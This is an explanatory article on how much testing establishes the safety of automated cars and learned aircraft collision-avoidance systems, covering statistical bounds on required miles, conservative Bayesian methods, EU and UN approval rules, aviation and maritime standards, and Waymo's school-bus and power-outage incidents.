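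They also describe a related method by de Gelder and colleagues that estimates the failure rate per hour. The tester estimates how often each type of scenario occurs in an hour of driving, simulates the car's response, and adds up the expected failures. If a car meets two cut-ins an hour and crashes in one of every 100,000, cut-ins cause one crash per 50,000 hours. The total omits failures in any scenario type missing from the list, and de Gelder's team concluded that identifying all the relevant types needs more research.

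### Driving enough miles

Test driving in ordinary traffic avoids the problem of choosing scenarios because, as Zhao and his co-authors point out, miles on the road are in effect a random sequence of scenarios from the operational profile. This approach is difficult, however, because serious failures are rare.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a widely cited report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive. In 2013, US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles without a death is

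n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

This is the same zero-failure bound, applied to miles instead of scenarios. At 95 percent confidence, it requires 275 million miles without a failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015.

The figure assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the actual death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the death rate for human driving, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

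Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so a fleet can show that its rates of them are low with far less driving. The same formula gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, if none occur.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would presumably already be in everyday use, so most of the evidence would arrive after the decision to release the cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that an accurate measurement may be impossible until a great many automated vehicles are on the road.

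The calculation also assumes that the car, the roads and the traffic stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, agrees that this is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because people continue to claim high levels of safety from far too little driving.

There is no simple way to convert scenario tests into miles driven. Betschinske and colleagues describe one attempt, which estimates how far a car drives in an average scenario and uses that to convert the number of scenarios into distance. The method gives the number of scenarios to run but doesn't determine which ones.

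### How far testing alone can go

The requirements for aircraft are stricter still. Littlewood and Strigini start from a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They consider it reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

They then ask what an observer with no prior knowledge can conclude when a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives another t hours is

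t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, an observer would first have to watch a billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on a single system.

Finding and repairing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. In one command and control system, engineers raised the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 time units as the number of observed failures grew from 40 to 130. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units over the same period. Testing nearly 12 times as long made the system less than 4 times as reliable, because frequent faults appear early and only the rare ones remain. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, which engineers can rule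 out only by running the system for a long time again.

A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. Suppose a team has used the same method on ten earlier products and all ten met their targets. If we assume no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next product also meets its target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent chance of missing the target is far too high for a system that must almost never fail.

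Computers have become much faster since 1993, and simulation can now supply millions of encounters. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that this allows far more testing. But as the statistical uncertainty shrinks, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test program is correct and whether it judges each run properly. Three million passes against intruders that never turn support a claimed failure probability of one in a million only for traffic that never turns. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them. How much a test can establish depends on the system and on what else is known about it.

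### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on the road. In Bayesian inference, they express that belief as a probability distribution over the failure rate, called a prior, and update it with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the updated estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which is usually hard to justify.

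Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a statement such as "we are 90 percent confident that the car meets its safety goal", together with a lower limit on any car's probability of failure. Many prior distributions fit this description, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

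Let π be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the engineer wants to rule out. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is at most p is at least

π(1 − ε)ⁿ / [π(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − π)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, every car's failure rate is very close to p, whether or not the car meets the goal. A car with a rate just above p is dangerous enough to reject, but it would often complete the tests without a failure.

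Suppose the goal is a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and the claim is only that it is at least as safe as they are. For 95 percent confidence, the required miles without a death are:

| Method | Miles |
|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock, no prior knowledge | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million |

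Prior confidence of 90 percent reduces the required driving by three quarters. For a more modest claim, such as a failure rate below one in a thousand with a goal of one in ten thousand, the formula gives about 830 failure-free tests instead of 3,000. With 95 percent prior confidence, the car would need no test miles, because the engineer would already have the confidence the test was meant to provide. Most of the dispute therefore shifts to the basis for the prior confidence.

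For a learned controller, the best source of prior confidence is probably a simple safety backup that doesn't depend on learning, such as a monitor that brakes when the gap becomes too small. Engineers can verify such a backup by conventional means. Simulations and proofs about the network can add some confidence too. A prior based only on the developer's optimism would only make the result look more rigorous.

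The conservative method requires far more miles once failures occur. If 43 people had died, in line with a fatality rate 20 percent below the rate for human drivers, a standard Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior would require 6.4 billion miles to support that rate. The conservative method would require 79 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence.

It also shows how much an update can cost. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers believe that the new version is at least as safe:

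| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If engineers are 80 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. This is because they started with 90 percent confidence that the old version met the safety goal, which is a stronger belief than that the new version is no worse than its predecessor. After retraining a network, engineers will often struggle to justify even 99 percent confidence that it is no worse.

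### How companies decide that they have tested enough

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with nine testing experts at nine companies in six countries. None described an established method for telling when scenario coverage is sufficient or scenarios are realistic enough.

The companies combine several criteria. The experts mentioned requirements set before the tests, coverage figures, collision rates, certification tests and comparisons with human drivers. One company releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. One expert said it was hard to know how much road data would show that a system was mature. Two said they relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear. Deadlines and budgets also affect the amount of testing, and can lead teams to accept known limitations.

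The study had only nine participants, seven of them recruited through existing contacts, so it can't show how common each practice is. Its main finding agrees with the literature review by Betschinske et al., which found measures of coverage but no specific thresholds for how much is enough. Given the formulas above, a universal threshold seems unlikely, because the same coverage can occur with very different failure rates and the acceptable rate depends on how much harm a failure does.

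### What a fixed set does well

A fixed set is still better for several purposes. One failed scenario proves that a fault exists, even if the operational profile is unknown. In the comparison above, 100 tests in the rare class almost always found its fault, whereas a car in ordinary traffic would meet it only once in 10,000 scenarios. Waiting for that fault to appear on the road would be indefensible if it could kill someone.

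Testers can also repeat a simulated scenario exactly, which makes a failure much easier to diagnose. An expert in Song and colleagues' study described critical failures that happened only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under the same conditions. Track tests can be repeated, but not exactly. Betschinske and his co-authors note that testers need precise control of every vehicle to repeat a complex scenario and can't exactly reproduce the weather and other surroundings.

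Exact repetition is especially useful after an update. If the old version passed a scenario and the new one fails it under identical conditions, the update caused the change, and the tester needs neither a traffic model nor a large sample to know this. But the test can catch only faults that appear in the scenarios it includes. If it included only one scenario from the rare class, it would have a 10 percent chance of catching a new fault that affects a tenth of that class.

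Developers who rerun the same set for every release also tend to adjust the controller until it passes. The set then becomes steadily less informative about other encounters, even if it still catches old faults that return. A team that wants a failure rate as well should draw a fresh random sample from a traffic model for each release and keep those encounters out of training.

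## How scenario results count toward approval

In Europe, a maker can't sell a driverless vehicle until an authority has approved its type, and aviation authorities approve collision avoidance equipment in a similar way. Vehicle and aviation authorities both count passed scenarios as evidence, but they also examine how the developer works, read its argument that the system is safe, and collect reports once the system is in service.

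### The scenarios that EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that serve a fixed area or route, as well as cars that park themselves. It applies whether or not the controller is learned. Its scenarios include these:

| Situation | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, unless another vehicle has cut in |
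| Another vehicle cuts in | Avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a limit |
| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist comes out from behind an obstruction | Reduce the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |

The regulation's values for cut-ins fit the formula

limit = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

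where v is the closing speed, β the vehicle's hardest braking, ρ the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ the time for the braking to build up. For most vehicles β is 6 m/s² and τ is 0.3 seconds, which makes the limit 0.1 seconds stricter than the direct rule in UN Regulation 157. If passengers are standing or unbelted, β falls to 2.4 m/s² and τ to 0.12 seconds.

In the earlier cut-in example, the closing speed was 30 km/h and the time to collision was 1.13 seconds. An ordinary robotaxi must avoid a crash when the time to collision is above 0.94 seconds, so a crash here would break the rule. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the limit is 1.90 seconds, so the same crash would not break the rule.

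The European rule for hidden pedestrians sets no minimum distance at which the pedestrian appears, so a car can meet it reliably only by slowing down before it reaches a blind spot. The rule therefore tests some of the anticipation that comparisons with a simulated driver leave out. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h before contact, slightly less than the rule requires.

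A manufacturer may use other values if it documents its assumptions, shows that they create no unreasonable risk, and supports them with in-service data. It must also add its own scenarios for critical situations and failures that it can reasonably foresee. The parameter ranges must not be limited to values already in databases.

### A target that tests cannot reach

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on EU accident data, but allows manufacturers to use other measures. The US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used equals 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at 25 miles per hour, the speed they assumed for their test fleet.

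A maker would need 30 million hours without a death to support the EU figure with 95 percent confidence, according to the zero-failure formula. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would take five and a half years to reach that total. At exactly the target death rate, the fleet would average about one death every two years, so a first year without a death would be only weak evidence that it meets the target.

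The regulation instead requires the maker to set an overall target and support it with validation results, and to show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the vehicle adds no risk compared with a human driver. The second requirement prevents a good record in ordinary traffic from hiding a weakness with cyclists, for example. The regulation sets no required number of runs or coverage percentage, and mentions minimum coverage thresholds only as something an assessor may use.

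### What the authority checks itself

Manufacturers may use simulation for much of the evidence if they show that it matches physical tests, but the authority must still conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Most of these take place on a track, while tests of junctions, traffic rules and parking take place on real roads.

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a maker to tune the vehicle to the exact test. The cut-in tests must include some in which the vehicle can't avoid a collision. Another test checks that the vehicle doesn't brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole cover or a small branch, since it could otherwise pass many collision tests by braking for everything. Testers also introduce faults to see how the vehicle responds.

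These tests are only a small sample. The maker must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions. The authority therefore inspects the maker's hazard analysis, its method for selecting scenarios, and its test results. It also audits the safety management system, which is the company's processes for designing, testing, monitoring and updating the vehicle. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.

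Retraining a network can change its behavior everywhere, so an authority needs to know how the company will check the next version as well as how the present one performed. The audit examines how the company makes those checks, which scenario tests cannot do. But a good process is indirect evidence, because a company can follow all its procedures and still miss a dangerous encounter.

### Testing that continues on public roads

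After approval, the maker must report safety-critical occurrences without delay, including collisions that injure someone badly enough to need medical assistance. It has one month to report certain other problems that it needs to remedy. It must also file a yearly report showing that performance in service is consistent with the pre-approval assessment. New safety-relevant scenarios belong in these reports too.

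Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that this arrangement never resolves the uncertainty within the approval process. Regulators limit where the vehicles operate, test their overall behavior rather than their internal mechanisms, and keep adjusting the rules and the technology after deployment. Eriksson sees this as an experiment on the public that never formally ends.

The Commission says it requires the maker's documentation and data from service, in addition to performance tests, because automated driving systems are complex. The arithmetic above supports this choice, because no affordable test program could show in advance that a system meets the target death rate. It also supports Eriksson's description, since the missing evidence can come only from vehicles on the road. Eriksson's criticism is strongest where the authority depends on the maker's own reports, although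 authorities may request the underlying data.

The EU's small-series scheme has kept this experiment small by letting makers register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting that limit, starting with automated valet parking. The European Commission reasoned that such systems were ready for large-scale production and that UN steering and braking rules now accommodated them.

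The amendment adds stricter tests for these cars. They may not exceed 30 km/h, and they must avoid colliding with anything on, crossing or cutting into their path in the direction of travel. Testers take the smallest object that the car must detect and place it in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and near the top and bottom of ramps. Requiring the car to avoid every collision is realistic at low speed because a maker can lower the speed until the car can always stop in time. With the braking values above, a car needs about 8 meters to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.3 meters from 10 km/h.

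### The UN regulation of 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for common rules on fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that officials expected them to take effect in January 2027. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, the text is still a draft and will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement, meaning at least 13, object within six months. That seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those agreed.

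The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* explains that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence centers on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Scenario results support particular claims in that argument. For example, a maker might use cut-in tests to support the claim that the car handles merging traffic, and recorded traffic to justify the range of gaps tested.

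According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach suits a technology that works in many different places, but it makes results harder to compare.

Regulation 157 supplies two models of a careful driver, though they can disagree. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* instead treats the careful driver as a general concept. Makers would explain how they apply it, and no single approach would be presumed better. Two makers could therefore choose models that brake at different times and judge the same collision differently. The authority would have to notice that difference in their safety cases. The UN working party was still reviewing the guidance in September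 2026.

Its judgment will matter beyond one country because, under the 1958 agreement, vehicles from one participating country can enter the others' markets without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. China's representative described national rules based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), regards the UN rules as a beginning, not "definitive validation of this technology".

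### How ACAS X became a standard

Each car maker has to justify its own controller, but the developers of ACAS X validated one decision table that all manufacturers of the system could use. Katz and colleagues explain that manufacturers look up values in this table instead of translating a complex set of rules into code. Updating the logic requires only a new table.

This made a very large validation effort worthwhile. It combined the simulated encounters, stress tests, scripted flights and airline flights described earlier.

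RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write avionics standards, published the performance standard for ACAS Xa in 2018 as DO-385 and ED-256. It defines what the equipment must do and how a manufacturer shows that the equipment does it. An aviation authority can approve a manufacturer's unit against the standard, but installing that unit in a particular aircraft requires a separate approval.

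The nine-month operational evaluation of TCAS on airline flights revealed alert and tracking problems that remained after the scripted flights. Scripted flights bring two aircraft together in a planned way, so they are a poor test of how often a system interrupts pilots in ordinary traffic. TCAS's nuisance alerts were especially common around busy airports, where some pilots were keeping clear of each other by sight. It would be difficult to reproduce that mix of traffic with a few test aircraft.

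However, the airline flights could not measure collision risk. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so the entire fleet would have only about one collision in nine years. Engineers need simulated encounters to estimate that risk, and they need ordinary flights to find out whether pilots find the system acceptable.

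Developers validated the published table, and regulators accepted it. A neural network that gives the same advisory as the table 98 percent of the time is still a different controller, so its manufacturer can't rely on the table's approval alone. The remaining 2 percent could include the advisories that led to the collisions Bak and Tran found.

### Rules for learned components in aircraft

Under conventional avionics certification, developers must trace software back to written requirements. Aviation bodies have been developing an alternative to this tracing for learned components, but their documents differ in legal weight.

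EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a proposal on AI trustworthiness (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07) in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Manufacturers can't use it as a basis for approval until EASA adopts a final version.

EASA's earlier concept paper, from 2024, shows what such rules would require. Developers would define the operating conditions for the learned component, show that the training data represents them, and provide evidence of how well the component performs on new inputs. EASA calls this learning assurance. Encounter tests would contribute to it, but a high score on a fixed list of encounters would not replace evidence about the data and the training.

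The concept paper covered systems that assist people or work alongside them. It left out reinforcement learning and left more autonomous systems for later. An ACAS Xu network that learned from a table and advised a remote pilot would fit this scope fairly well, but a controller that learned by trial and error and steered the aircraft itself would fall outside it.

EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE have worked together on ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for developing aircraft products with machine learning. It is meant to give manufacturers an agreed way to satisfy an authority's requirements. The drafters focused first on models that finish training before they enter service. Such a standard describes how to develop and check a component, but doesn't list encounters that every controller must pass.

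The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in operation. A controller that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it passed its encounter tests. The roadmap favors introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It is a plan for developing approval methods, so a controller can't become "compliant" with it by passing tests. The separate Part 108 proposal would change which aircraft gives way, but it doesn't settle how to certify a network that makes that decision.

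### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been preparing a code for autonomous cargo ships in stages. Under a timetable its safety committee set in June 2025, a voluntary code was due to be adopted in May 2026, followed by a period of gathering experience. A mandatory code would then be adopted by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032.

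The code supplements the existing conventions, and the COLREGs still apply to autonomous ships, so other crews don't have to learn a separate set of maneuvers. An earlier IMO review concluded that the COLREGs should remain the reference point and keep as much of their current content as possible.

Even with the COLREGs retained, compliance is hard to test. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and Rule 2 refers to the ordinary practice of seamen. A designer has to turn both into requirements for sensors and software, and an authority has to judge the result. Scenario sets such as DNV's 55 screening situations can support that judgment, but passing them would not show that a ship complies in every encounter.

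### School buses and dark traffic lights

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator usually acts after a defect appears. Two episodes with Waymo's robotaxis show that failures can emerge in service despite testing before release.

In October 2025, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that was letting children off. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and its flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of similar violations. Waymo changed its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported further violations after the update.

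A stopped school bus is an obvious item for a scenario list, so the weakness was probably in particular versions of the scenario, such as an unusual angle or a hidden signal, which a single test with a clearly visible bus would not have revealed. The later violations also show why a repair needs tests of many variations, because replaying the original incident can only confirm that the car now handles that bus correctly.

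The second episode began on December 20, 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion, and California regulators looked into the disruption. Waymo's software already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm what they had detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo then gave the cars information about regional power failures so that they could proceed with less hesitation.

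A single car tested at one dark junction would probably have passed, because a remote worker would have answered promptly. The EU regulation requires scenarios that include failures of remote support when a vehicle depends on it. To catch this fault, a tester would also have to vary the number of cars requesting help at once, which no description of a single encounter includes.
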